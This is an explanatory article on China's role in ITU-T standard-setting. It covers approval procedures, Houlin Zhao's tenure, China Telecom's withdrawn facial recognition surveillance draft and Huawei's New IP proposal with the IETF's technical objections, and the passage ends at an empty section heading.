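# China and the International Telecommunication Union: facial recognition standards, New IP and the contest for leadership

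## How the ITU sets standards, and Houlin Zhao's years in charge (2015–2022)

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its 194 member states use it to allocate radio spectrum, agree technical standards and help poorer countries build networks. It was founded in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union and became a UN agency in 1947. From January 2015 to the end of 2022 its Secretary-General was Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had already worked there for almost three decades. During his tenure, Chinese companies brought the ITU proposals for facial recognition standards and for a redesigned Internet protocol called New IP, and Western governments organised against them. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him on 1 January 2023.

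As Secretary-General, Zhao did not draft ITU standards or vote on them. Companies and governments do that in committees, whose rules explain much of what happened to the Chinese proposals.

### From contribution to Recommendation

The ITU has three sectors. ITU-R handles radio spectrum and satellite orbits, ITU-D handles development, and ITU-T writes standards for networks and the services that run on them. Both Chinese proposals went to ITU-T. Its standards are called Recommendations because they are voluntary until a state writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract.

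Companies and other bodies can pay to join ITU-T as Sector Members, which lets them submit proposals and sit on its committees alongside governments. Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, puts the number of non-state members across the whole agency at about 900 and dates their formal role in its decisions to 1994. Delegates have remarked that companies now write the standards more than governments do.

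A proposal starts as a contribution, a document that a member sends to a Study Group, the committee for one technical field. A Study Group can only approve texts that fall within its Questions, the standing topics on its work programme. If no Question fits, someone has to propose one. Under Resolution 1, the sector's rules of procedure (ITU, 2024), the Study Group then considers whether the purpose is clear, how urgent the work is and whether another group or standards body already does it. Normally at least four members must promise practical support, such as supplying an editor or hosting meetings. Those present must reach consensus, and the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), which advises on ITU-T's priorities between its four-yearly assemblies, reviews the text. A Question with policy or regulatory implications also goes to the member states for a two-month consultation,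 and 70 percent of those that reply must approve it.

A company whose idea fits an existing Question skips most of this. It submits its contribution, argues for it in the meeting and can offer an editor, who maintains the draft from one meeting to the next. The work typically takes about two years. Whoever volunteers to do it controls the wording, and so has much of the influence over the content.

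### The fast route and the slow one

Each draft follows one of two routes to approval. The Traditional Approval Process (TAP) is for texts with policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt. All other drafts, the vast majority, go through the Alternative Approval Process (AAP). Both routes produce Recommendations of the same status. ITU-T introduced AAP in 2001 because industry wanted standards sooner, and ITU estimates in *Standards approval* that it cut approval times by 80 to 90 percent. Until the mid-1990s, an average standard took around four years to approve and publish; approval now takes about two months.

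AAP begins when the Study Group gives "consent", meaning that the members present think the text is mature. The Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), ITU-T's secretariat, then posts the text and opens a four-week Last Call, in which any member state or Sector Member can comment. If nobody comments except to correct typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote or another meeting. If somebody objects, the group's experts try to revise the text to resolve the objection, and the Director can post it again for a three-week Additional Review. If that review brings substantive comments, the draft goes back to a Study Group meeting.

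At that meeting the rules still favour approval. Under the version that ITU (2023) circulated for discussion, it takes two opposing states to block a draft. The edition that ITU (2024) brought into force the following January did not change the process. A single state can, however, move a draft to the slow route by declaring that the text has, or might have, policy or regulatory implications.

A standard for video surveillance shows how quietly AAP can work. ITU's *Requirements for big data enhanced visual surveillance services* (F.743.7, 2019) covers systems that analyse large amounts of video and sensor data. StandICT.eu (2019), a European catalogue of standards, lists video retrieval, event detection and "status prediction" among the services. The editor posted the draft on 27 March 2019 and a revision a day later, in a file that only ITU account holders could open. Study Group 16 gave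 consent on 29 March, and the text became a Recommendation 46 days later, on 14 May.

The surveillance standard's record carries the status code A, which ITU's *About AAP* defines as approval of the text as it stood during Last Call. Drafts that change after comments get other codes. So no government or company got the text changed, and none had it moved to TAP. Resolution 1 lists tariffs, accounting, numbering and addressing as examples of policy matters, but not privacy.

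Under TAP, only states decide. First the Study Group "determines" that the draft is mature. Then, at least three months before the deciding meeting, the Director writes to all member states to ask whether the Study Group may consider approving it. At least 70 percent of the states that answer yes or no must agree, so if 20 states answer, seven can stop the draft. If enough states agree, the draft is approved only if no state delegation at the meeting opposes it.

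Draft Q.5057 failed at the consultation stage in July 2026. It set technical requirements for a global registry of the identity numbers that manufacturers give to mobile phones, to catch counterfeit handsets and handsets with altered numbers. ITU (2026) lists it among the drafts that Study Group 11 determined in March. The consultation opened on 1 April with ITU's *TSB Circular 125* (2026), and states had until 2 July to reply. On 27 July the Director announced in ITU's *TSB Circular 151* (2026) that the draft had not met the condition for the Study Group to consider it. The circular gives no tally or reasons.

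The registry had nothing to do with facial recognition or New IP, but any state can block a draft in the same way. Very few texts can be blocked like this. At the July meeting, Study Group 11 consented to 17 drafts under AAP, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026). TAP does not always end in refusal, either. In March the same group had approved another draft, Q.5015, after consulting the states, and had turned a third draft into a Technical Report, which is not a standard.

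Members fight over which route a draft takes because they know it matters. A document list from ITU (2026) shows that in July 2026 Russia and at least one other state asked Study Group 11 to move a draft on quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys, from AAP to TAP.

### Why China takes its proposals to the ITU

Diplomats call rule-making multilateral when governments hold the decisive votes, and multistakeholder when companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups take part on roughly equal terms with officials. The ITU is a multilateral body with a large corporate membership. The usual example of a multistakeholder body is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the Internet's core protocols. American and European firms put much of their effort into the IETF, the IEEE (the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards) and 3GPP (the partnership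 that writes standards for mobile networks).

China came late to the institutions that shaped the Internet, and analysts whom Wouters quotes describe a long-standing worry that Chinese representatives had no seat when others wrote the rules. At the ITU, China has a seat by right, as does every developing country, each with a vote equal to that of the United States. A small ministry that could never follow a dozen industry groups can still send someone to Geneva. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* repeats the view of Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, an Internet rights group, that African states tend to go along with what China and the ITU put forward because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves.

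If governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, a company whose products already match a new Recommendation has a commercial advantage in their next tender. Chinese firms sell surveillance equipment in many of these countries. The argument is plausible, but there is less evidence that governments turn Recommendations into national policy than its frequent repetition suggests. That evidence comes mostly from *Financial Times* reporting in 2019 and 2020 and the people quoted there, and much less from any count of laws or contracts.

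European governments prefer the IETF, arguing that its decisions are transparent and made from the bottom up, while the ITU works from the top down and leaves out some of those affected. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that government membership is what allows authoritarian states to push harmful standards through the ITU. F.743.7 does not fit that argument well, because it passed through a process in which companies have the same right to comment as states and no government had to vote for it. Only governments could have declared that it had policy implications, which was the surest way to slow it down, and none did.

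The best figures on the size of the Chinese presence come from Klotz (2023), *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, which covers almost 50,000 contributions to ITU standardization from more than 800 governments and private actors between 2000 and 2022. The Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom stand out as drivers of the work, in transport and access networks among other areas. Wouters adds that China is known for sending the largest delegation to the Study Groups, but gives no headcount, and cites a 2020 estimate that Huawei alone had introduced some 2,000 proposals for new standards. The two sources can't reliably be used together to calculate Huawei's share of contributions, because they cover different periods and may not count the same thing.

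Even a good count would measure effort more than influence. A contribution can be an entire draft or a correction to one paragraph. It can fail, and even if it succeeds, nobody may use the resulting Recommendation. A large delegation has no more votes than a small one, but it can staff more drafting sessions, which is a real advantage with only 42 of 194 countries in the room. Study Group posts are worth counting because, when an AAP draft receives comments, the chair decides, in consultation with the secretariat, whether to revise the text or take it straight to a meeting. An official of India's communications ministry currently makes that decision in Study Group 11.

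### Zhao's career and conduct

Zhao rose through the standards side of the ITU. He had been an engineer in China's posts and telecommunications department, then spent 12 years as a senior counsellor in the ITU's standardization secretariat and won two terms as its Director. He became Deputy Secretary-General in January 2007. He won election as Secretary-General in Busan on 23 October 2014, at the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all member states meet every four years. ITU (2014) reported 152 votes from 156 ballot papers and no other candidate. In his *Post-Election Press Conference*, Zhao (2014) described the result as a sign that members were generally satisfied with the ITU's direction. Four years later in Dubai he won 176 votes from 178 ballot papers. ITU (2018) again recorded no opponent, so Western governments had not run a candidate against him in either election.

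The charge of partiality concerns how Zhao used his position. Wouters lists his tenure, alongside Chinese presidents at two other standards bodies, as part of a Chinese government strategy that ties influence in international organisations to the interests of Chinese firms. The parts of Zhao's record most relevant to the charge are the agreements he signed with Chinese institutions and what he told reporters about Huawei.

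In May 2017, at a forum in Beijing, the ITU signed an agreement with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Its stated aim was to help countries strengthen and connect their networks (China Daily, *ITU official vows to boost connectivity*). Shortly before, Zhao had told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that the ITU was "proud of the Belt and Road Initiative" (Zhang, 2017, *ITU Chief*). In an April 2019 interview, he called the initiative an "express train" for countries that joined it and said he would very likely sign another deal, with the Export-Import Bank of China (Kong, 2019, *ITU vows to join hands with China*). The list of agreements that the ITU put before its Council, the governing body between conferences, in 2019 includes a memorandum with that bank.

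Zhao defended himself on financial grounds. He told Kong that the ITU always needed resources for its projects, and that he hoped other countries would follow China's lead and invest more. China was also giving money to the ITU directly. After the 2018 vote, a Chinese vice-minister said that his government would continue to donate $2 million for work on the digital gap, according to CGTN's *China's Zhao Houlin re-elected as Secretary-General of ITU* (2018). Other agencies made similar agreements. The 2017 forum's list of results, in The World and Japan Database (2017), includes the World Meteorological Organization and the International Maritime Organization, and the 2019 Council list has a World Bank agreement next to the Chinese one. Zhao's warmest remarks also come from Chinese state media, which had good reason to print them. Still, he did make them, and fundraising did not require him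 to praise one member's foreign policy programme by name.

Zhao's remarks on Huawei are harder to excuse as fundraising. On 5 April 2019, while Washington was urging allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, he told reporters in Geneva that there was "no proof so far" against the company's equipment and that a blacklist without evidence was unfair. *Huawei a victim of politics, not evidence, says ITU chief* (Miles, 2019) has the fullest account. Zhao wanted Huawei to have an equal chance to bid, and to face charges if anyone found something wrong. In The National's *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*, he responded to the suspicion of favouritism by saying that Huawei had to follow every security standard and that the ITU's standards would "be the same for everyone".

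That is a fair principle, but it does not address the American complaint, which was about espionage through the equipment, not compliance with standards. Zhao also said in the same interview that each country has its own rules for verifying 5G equipment. If so, the ITU's lack of evidence was not very informative, and Zhao had little basis for taking a public position on a company from his own country.

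### What a Secretary-General controls

Zhao was responsible for managing the secretariat and carrying out the ITU's strategic plan. He could choose partners and sign agreements with them, and the Council was asked only to take note of the 2019 list. He could also put causes on the agenda and speak, in effect, for the UN on telecommunications. The Belt and Road agreements and the Huawei remarks fall within those powers.

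In both procedures for approving Recommendations, the Secretary-General is involved only at the end, to publish a text that others have already approved. The official most closely involved with the drafts is the TSB Director, whom the member states elect separately. Throughout Zhao's eight years as Secretary-General, the Director was Chaesub Lee of South Korea. The Director allocates ITU-T's staff and money, schedules its meetings and may consult Study Group chairs about candidates to lead the groups. In urgent cases the Director can let a new Question skip TSAG's review, unless it has policy implications. Zhao had held that job until the end of 2006, and presumably knew better than most how to get things done in the standards sector. But his formal role in standards was smaller as Secretary-General than it had been as Director.

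The fast route has worked the same way since Zhao left. In December 2023, almost a year later, Study Group 16 consented to H.626.6, ITU's *Architecture for big data application in video surveillance systems* (2024), which deals with searching and mining surveillance video across time and place. It became a Recommendation 61 days later, again with the status code A.

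## The facial recognition draft, from proposal to withdrawal (2017–2021)

On 24 November 2017 the ITU added a new draft on face recognition in video surveillance, labelled F.FRAVSReqs, to the work programme of Study Group 16, its committee for multimedia standards. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, had proposed it. The ITU's public entry for the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), names Doudou Hu and China Telecom's Yuan Zhang as editors.

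The group had worked on surveillance before. ITU (2015) had published F.743.1, a Recommendation for systems that pick out "specific objects, behaviours or attributes" in video and turn them into structured data. The new draft applied the idea to faces. During a meeting in Geneva in October 2019, the editor posted an updated version, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* (2019), in a file that only ITU account holders could open. The press reported on the drafts seven weeks later.

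### The leaked drafts

On 1 December 2019 the Financial Times reported, in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, that leaked ITU documents showed Chinese companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The companies included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua, and China Telecom. Earlier that year the US government had put Dahua on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for its part in abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China.

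The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's findings. The draft required facial recognition systems to store the features they detected in a database, including race, skin colour, "face style", birthmarks and scars. Its suggested uses included police examination of people in public places, checks on whether employees had turned up for work, and the arrest of criminals. It proposed finding fugitives in hiding by comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". This search works only if the authorities already hold face records for everyone who lives in the area, including people who are not suspects.

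These details come from the leaked texts. Other well-known parts of the story come from the reporters' interviews, as Biometric Update's account shows. An unnamed source who worked closely with the ITU told the newspaper that a proposed standard for smart street lights closely matched ZTE's product Smart Street 2.0. Unnamed delegates said that companies increasingly write the standards. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts had crossed from technical specification into policy.

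Wouters's separate description of the facial recognition draft supports much of the leak. The uses he lists include confirming a suspect's identity, police checks of identity cards, criminal fugitives, transport, entertainment, employee attendance and "trajectory tracking", or following a person's movements. He also confirms that China wanted the draft on the fast route, AAP. He does not mention race or skin colour, though. There is no particular reason to doubt that most damaging detail, but its only source is the Financial Times's reading of a document that the public has not seen.

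### Why a requirements standard can carry policy

Many technical standards specify how a system does something. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* gives the example of MP3, which specifies how to encode a sound file so that any device can play it and has no rule about what people may record. A requirements standard applies at an earlier stage and lists the functions a system must have to conform, often with examples of its uses.

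If conforming to the stored-attribute list means storing a person's race, the manufacturer needs software that assigns people to races, and the database needs a field for the result. A city that writes the standard into a tender would then be buying racial classification, perhaps without any official having asked for it. A manufacturer that had chosen not to build this function would have to add it or lose the contract, even though the Recommendation would remain formally voluntary.

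The street-light story concerns a different draft and a more ordinary issue, the head start a company gets when its product already conforms to a standard. The evidence that the two texts are alike is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source and no comparison has been published. A likeness would not prove bad faith, because engineers tend to describe the systems they know, but it would still matter to a competitor bidding against ZTE.

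There is still a reasonable case for common formats. A city may want to buy cameras from one firm and analysis software from another, but if the two cannot exchange data, it has to stay with its first supplier. Axios notes that facial recognition has legitimate uses, such as finding missing persons, and that different brands can share data only if their file formats and hardware match. Even a list of attributes can help, since two systems can exchange a description of a person only if they use the same fields.

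Study Group 16 made the commercial argument in the terms of reference for its surveillance work, *Intelligent visual systems and services*. The document cites a growing need for systems to work together and a forecast that the market for visual surveillance would grow from about $37 billion in 2018 to $68 billion in 2023. But it also weakens the case for doing the work at the ITU, because it describes similar work by two other bodies. It says that ONVIF, an industry forum, had promoted common interfaces for security equipment since 2008 and had issued 22 service specifications by 2020, and that a committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) was also writing standards for video surveillance.

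In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published the first part of another standard covering facial recognition in surveillance, *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*. It covers software that estimates gender and age, the identification of the same person on several cameras, and assurance that privacy and data protection measures are fit for purpose. The 2024 edition includes guidance on compiling the watchlist against which a system compares faces. China Telecom was therefore not alone in wanting to standardise this technology, or even guesses about people's characteristics. Its draft differed in including race among the data to be stored and, by Wouters's account, in having no safeguards for personal data.

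### How the draft ended

The European Commission objected in the spring of 2020. According to Wouters, it argued that the draft, without the missing safeguards, was hard to reconcile with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, so nobody could implement it in the EU. It also argued that implementing the draft outside Europe could hamper transfers of Europeans' personal data to the countries that did so. The Commission therefore wanted the draft to follow the slower approval route, TAP.

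At a virtual meeting in April, the United States, Canada and Australia questioned whether the ITU had a mandate to set norms in this field. Romania later went further, arguing that standardization should wait until ethical limits for facial recognition had been defined. It cited concerns from other UN bodies, including the human rights office, which published a report on new technologies and peaceful protest that June.

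According to the ITU's entry, the draft moved to TAP in March 2020 and the group confirmed the change in June. If the March date is right, the Commission secured the change of procedure before the April meeting, where Wouters places most of the debate. The change was decisive because one state's opposition at the final meeting could now block the draft, and many states already opposed it.

In December 2020, China Telecom again asked the group to accept the standard, probably at an interim session of experts, since the ITU lists no full meeting of Study Group 16 between June 2020 and April 2021. Twenty-five states refused, with the Commission's support: 20 EU members, Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan. The draft failed even though a China Telecom employee chaired the discussion, an awkward arrangement given that the proposal was the company's own. In Wouters's words,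 the chair "seems to have had difficulties accepting the lack of consensus".

On 6 April 2021, nineteen European states proposed dropping the work. ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021) lists eighteen EU members and Norway as sources, with the EU as the twentieth. The Study Group met online from 19 to 30 April and agreed to stop the work. Only account holders can open the proposal, so its reasons are not public. The objections raised in 2020 are the most likely reasons, and Romania was among the sponsors.

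China Telecom's answer to those objections is less clear. Wouters describes the company pressing for acceptance but gives no reply on privacy, and neither the draft's entry nor the ITU's summary of the April meeting (ITU, 2021) includes one. ZTE, Dahua and the ITU did not immediately respond to the South China Morning Post when the story first broke. The summary lists the group's abandoned work on telepresence and vehicles but omits the facial recognition draft, the only discontinued item that newspapers had covered.

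### Who should check a standard for human rights

The objections came from governments because almost nobody else at the meetings was likely to raise them. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, told the Financial Times that ITU standards meetings had virtually no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection. The group's terms of reference partly support this. They list "security and privacy aspects" as a subject for study, but the outside bodies listed for cooperation are all standards organisations or industry groups, and none is a data protection authority.

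Ansari's second objection was that facial recognition was not mature enough for anyone to set standards. Involving more experts, the remedy for the first objection, might improve a draft, but immaturity is a reason not to write one yet. Romania held roughly this position.

Richard Wingfield of the internet rights group Global Partners Digital argued in 2017 that the ITU was the wrong place to discuss privacy. He said that the UN Human Rights Council and other bodies had more expertise and a clearer mandate, and that many ITU members restrict privacy at home. He was concerned with the ITU shaping national privacy laws and policies, but the same problem applies to surveillance standards, where a committee could add weak safeguards and give them the UN's name.

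Wouters argues that the ITU may be regarded as legally bound to respect and promote human rights. Article IV of the 1947 agreement that made the ITU a UN specialized agency requires it to let the UN submit formal recommendations and to consult with the UN about them, with regard to the UN's own obligation to promote the aims in Article 55 of its Charter, which include universal respect for human rights. Wouters suggests that the UN's Economic and Social Council recommend building human rights into all such rule-making, possibly with the High Commissioner for Human Rights as a consultant.

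The agreement supports the suggestion better than it supports the conclusion. The article creates a duty to receive and discuss recommendations, but not to follow them, and it does not set up a review of individual drafts.

In 2019, Axios suggested that a technical body might not be an effective place to settle humanitarian disputes, but acknowledged that critics of China's treatment of the Uyghurs had few other places to go. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, raised a related objection when the UN human rights office took up technical standards in 2023, opposing human rights review inside standards bodies.

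In this case, the slower approval process, TAP, served as a human rights review. It worked because European governments had a privacy law to defend and diplomats to send. It is a poor general safeguard because it depends on a government noticing a draft and caring about it. A year earlier, the big-data surveillance standard F.743.7 had passed without any state moving it to TAP.

### The surveillance work that continued

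The April 2021 decision removed one draft. At the same meeting, the surveillance experts completed three others for the fast route, on software-defined cameras, edge computing in video surveillance and tests for surveillance networks, and started four new items. China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei had proposed one of the new items, on intelligent surveillance cameras, in ITU's *Propose to initiate a new work item F.IVS-ISC* (2021). They posted it on 5 April, a day before the European proposal was posted, so they had not devised it as a substitute in response.

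The camera draft was ready for consent under AAP in October 2022. ITU published it that December as F.743.19, the 24-page *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022). The standard sorts the analysis functions that run inside a camera and sets requirements for grading them. ITU's official summary (2022) lists video diagnosis, tampering detection, video enhancement, "target detection and feature extraction" and the identification of behaviour. It does not mention faces, but "feature extraction" could cover a face as easily as a coat or a car. The summary is therefore not enough to establish whether F.743.19 grades cameras on face analysis, or whether it is the facial recognition standard under another name.

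A companion standard from the same month, F.743.22, covers systems for training the software. According to ITU (2022), such a system collects video and images from a surveillance network, helps to label them, trains recognition algorithms on them and puts the improved versions back into the network. This is relevant to a 2019 Financial Times report that Chinese companies wanted African data to improve their recognition of people with darker skin. The summary of F.743.22 does not cover where footage may come from or whose faces it may show.

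The draft most similar to the abandoned one dealt with vehicle recognition. It was registered in August 2018 (ITU, *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems*, 2018), and two of its three editors were Hu and Zhang, the editors of the facial recognition draft. It stayed on the fast route throughout, and the group gave consent on 17 October 2025, more than seven years after registration (ITU, *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems*, 2025). The text, F.743.36, is dated December 2025. It covers function, service, performance and data security, and its fields of application include public security (ITU, 2025).

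Tracking a car often means tracking its owner, so the two drafts raised some of the same questions. But vehicle recognition does not involve storing anyone's race, and the vehicle recognition draft includes data security requirements, which Wouters could not find in the facial recognition draft.

Study Group 21 has since taken over this work. In November 2025 it registered a work item, *Foundation model-based intelligent video surveillance systems* (ITU, 2025), with support from Dahua, China Telecom, China Mobile and Zhejiang University. Foundation models are large AI systems trained on broad data to handle many tasks. The proposed system would combine them with computer vision to analyse video in real time, predict risks, issue early warnings and write reports in ordinary language. The target date is 2028. By January 2026 the item was listed under the Traditional Approval Process (TAP),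 so governments will decide on it, whereas China had wanted the facial recognition draft to go through the Alternative Approval Process (AAP).

Most of what the surveillance experts finished in July 2026 was less contentious. Of the five drafts they sent forward for approval, four cover the inspection of equipment such as solar farms, electricity substations and cable channels, and the fifth covers digital models for video surveillance systems (ITU, 2026). Losing the facial recognition draft does not appear to have harmed the standing of Zhang, its former editor. She now co-chairs the working party above the surveillance experts with an American from Nokia, and she is an editor of all six items the experts started that May (ITU, 2026).

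### Do developing countries adopt these standards?

The claim that developing countries turn ITU standards into policy comes largely from one Financial Times article, which attributed it to "experts". Biometric Update repeated the claim, and Wouters cites both articles.

The later accounts document sales of surveillance technology, but none mentions a law, regulation or public tender that refers to an ITU surveillance standard. In a 2019 paper, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, counted 63 countries to which Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology, 36 of them members of the Belt and Road Initiative. Wouters names Angola, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe as customers for surveillance infrastructure. Uganda had bought a camera system with facial recognition from Huawei.

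Those purchases count somewhat against the claim, because Uganda bought its system even though the facial recognition draft never became a Recommendation. Price, finance and a supplier willing to build the whole network may be enough to explain such deals. A standard could still matter later, when a city wants to extend its network or change supplier.

Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, another US think tank, described a more direct mechanism to Axios, in which China offers equipment and funding on condition that the recipient uses Chinese standards. If he is right, a country can become bound to a standard through a loan or supply contract without its ministry ever adopting it as policy. The evidence would be in those contracts, but Axios does not cite one.

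## Huawei's New IP proposal and why it stalled (2019 onwards)

Huawei and its partners brought New IP, a redesigned Internet protocol, to ITU-T in September 2019. Unlike facial recognition, which resembled work that Study Group 16 was already doing, New IP fell within the IETF's field, where the ITU had no role. The argument was therefore about who should write a new protocol as well as whether the Internet needed one.

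### What IP does

The Internet consists of more than 60,000 separate networks, which belong to phone companies, universities, businesses and governments and run on different equipment. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules they share. Durand (2021) explains in *New IP* that the sender splits data into packets, typically of 1,500 bytes, and that each packet has a header with enough information for routers to forward it. A router can forward a packet whether it holds part of an email or a film, and whether it arrived by fibre or satellite.

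Engineers call IP the Internet's narrow waist because it sits between many kinds of network below and many kinds of application above. Anyone who invents a new radio link only has to make it carry IP packets, and existing applications can run over it. Replacing IP itself is much harder, because two devices that use different packet headers cannot communicate without a translator between them. IPv4, which dates from 1981, is still in use alongside IPv6, the successor the IETF created some two decades before Huawei's proposal.

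### Contribution C83

The proposal reached TSAG, ITU-T's advisory group, as contribution C83 on 10 September 2019. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, names Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, as its backers. The entry for the document, ITU's *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019), lists the same three companies but has China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology instead of CAICT. The academy belongs to the ministry, which may explain the mix-up. Some press reports also include China Telecom, but it did not sign C83. It joined China Mobile and Huawei in February 2020 on a follow-up document, ITU's *New IP potential standards in 2021* (2020).

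Sharp's discussion paper for the Internet Society, *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, quotes the main requests in C83, which only ITU account holders can open. The backers wanted ITU-T to start long-term research at once, continue it in the next four-year study period and produce a "top-down design for the future network". In a tutorial at the same meeting, Huawei suggested that Study Groups set up new Questions for the work. There was no finished protocol to approve. The timing suited the backers because the next WTSA, the assembly that sets ITU-T's programme, was then due in November 2020.

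TSAG neither accepted nor rejected the idea. On 27 September it sent C83 and the tutorial to every Study Group for comment (ITU's *LS/o on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019)). Study Group 16 replied in October that work on delivering holograms would be premature, but that the transport protocol in the tutorial could help multimedia delivery in general (ITU's *LS/r on new IP, shaping future network* (2019)). The group's contact for this reply worked for Huawei. Sharp quotes the comment about holograms but omits the one about the transport protocol.

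### What Huawei wanted to change

The backers of C83 saw three faults in the existing network: its designers had only telephones and computers in mind, it risked breaking up into "islands", and it needed better security and trust. Jiang's Huawei slides from October 2019, *New IP Networking for Network 2030*, describe the remedies in more detail.

One proposed change was a new kind of address. An IP address has a fixed length and identifies where a device attaches to the network. Huawei considered this too rigid for small sensors, which could manage with shorter addresses, and for users who want a service and do not care which machine provides it. New IP would allow addresses of variable length, and "semantic" addresses that name a person, a device, a service or a piece of content. In one of Jiang's examples, a user asks for a computing task. The router at the edge of the network looks up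 the task in a table, which ranks machine A ahead of a backup, and forwards the request to A.

Huawei expected a mixture of satellite, industrial and sensor networks by 2030, which it called "ManyNets". It argued that if each network used its own protocol internally, they would need complex translators to reach one another. New IP's flexible addresses were meant to cover all of them. For a satellite network, Jiang proposed that a gateway add the destination's geographical coordinates to the packet header. The satellites would pass the packet towards those coordinates, and a second gateway would remove the coordinates at the other end.

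Huawei wanted guaranteed delivery times for uses such as remote surgery. IP works on "best effort": routers forward packets when they can, without guaranteeing delivery or timing. Most packets arrive quickly, but a few get stuck in queues, and a surgeon guiding a robot from another city cannot work around those delays. Jiang's "deterministic forwarding" would limit the worst delay as well as the average. For surgery, the target was an end-to-end delay below 50 milliseconds that varied by less than 200 microseconds. Huawei also wanted far more capacity, since by Jiang's figures a moving 70-inch hologram would need 1.9 terabits per second even after 1,000-to-1 compression.

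The built-in security was a response to forged sender addresses, which let attackers flood a target with traffic without revealing where it comes from. Jiang's design gives each user an encrypted identifier and each packet a cryptographic code that routers at the edge of a network check before letting the packet through. An "auditing agent" in each network would help hold senders accountable.

### The engineers' replies

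The IETF replied on 30 March 2020 in *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*. It pointed out that billions of devices other than telephones and computers already used IP, and that it had published guidance on running Internet traffic over satellites in 1999. The Internet Society gives the newer example of Starlink, for which SpaceX designed its own routing system to find the best path through constantly moving satellites. The rest of the Internet treats the constellation as one more network that carries IP packets. Starlink therefore meets much of the need that Jiang's satellite example was meant to show, without any change to IP.

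The IETF also found a contradiction. C83 warned against network islands that need translators, yet the proposals called for different address systems that could communicate with each other. Without a common layer beneath them, those systems would need translators too, which add delay and make the network more fragile. Ten networks with unrelated address systems could need 45 translators, one for each pair, but would need none if they all carried IP.

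An old router cannot read a new header just because the header contains an IPv4 address. This weakens any argument by Huawei that New IP would itself be the common layer, although Jiang's slides promise compatibility with IPv4 and IPv6. ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's names and addresses, concluded in an October 2020 paper that New IP would have to run in parallel with the current Internet and connect to it through gateways. Those gateways would also be translators, linking New IP to the largest network, the existing Internet. Any significant deployment would probably take decades, according to ICANN's *Technical Content*.

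The speed of light limits the distance over which some of the delay targets can be met. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. The table uses the fibre speed to calculate the maximum distance for four targets from Jiang's slides. It allows no time for routers or computers, so real distances would be shorter.

| Use | Maximum delay | Farthest sender by fibre | Farthest sender if a reply must also arrive in time |
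|---|---|---|---|
| Holograms | 1 ms | 200 km | 100 km |
| Self-driving vehicles | 5 ms | 1,000 km | 500 km |
| Augmented and virtual reality | 20 ms | 4,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Remote surgery | 50 ms | 10,000 km | 5,000 km |

A signal takes 100 milliseconds to travel the roughly 20,000 km to the far side of the world by fibre, and 67 even in a vacuum, so no protocol can deliver one-millisecond service worldwide. The Internet Society says ITU-T's own Study Group 12 clearly explained this limit in a text it sent to TSAG in September 2020.

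Deterministic forwarding, however, was mainly meant to stop a few packets from arriving much later than the rest, which is possible over any distance despite the limit set by the speed of light. Critics responded that the IETF and the IEEE already had groups writing standards for predictable delivery. Sharp concedes that these efforts tend to focus on networks under a single operator, while C83's backers wanted guarantees across the globe.

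That gap was real, but a new protocol was unlikely to close it. In the 1990s the IETF standardised a way for applications to reserve capacity in the routers along a path. Some companies used it on their own networks, but it never became a general Internet service, because it was complex and expensive to run across many operators, who would also have had to bill one another. As Sharp notes, C83 and the tutorial do not discuss those costs.

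Much the same applies to security. Methods for detecting forged addresses have existed for years, but Jiang complains that more than a third of networks lack this protection. By that figure, almost two-thirds already have it under the existing protocol. The others could add it without New IP, and might not switch on New IP's version either. Sharp cites the precedent of IPsec, an encryption system that was part of the original IPv6 specification but that consumer networks have hardly used.

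The IETF asked ITU-T not to accept proposals to change IETF technologies until the IETF had discussed them. The IETF had an interest in keeping control of IP, but its complaint that nobody had formally submitted New IP to it was fair. The proponents had presented the idea at a side meeting during the IETF's November 2019 gathering in Singapore, and side meetings are not part of the formal agenda.

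### The charge of state control

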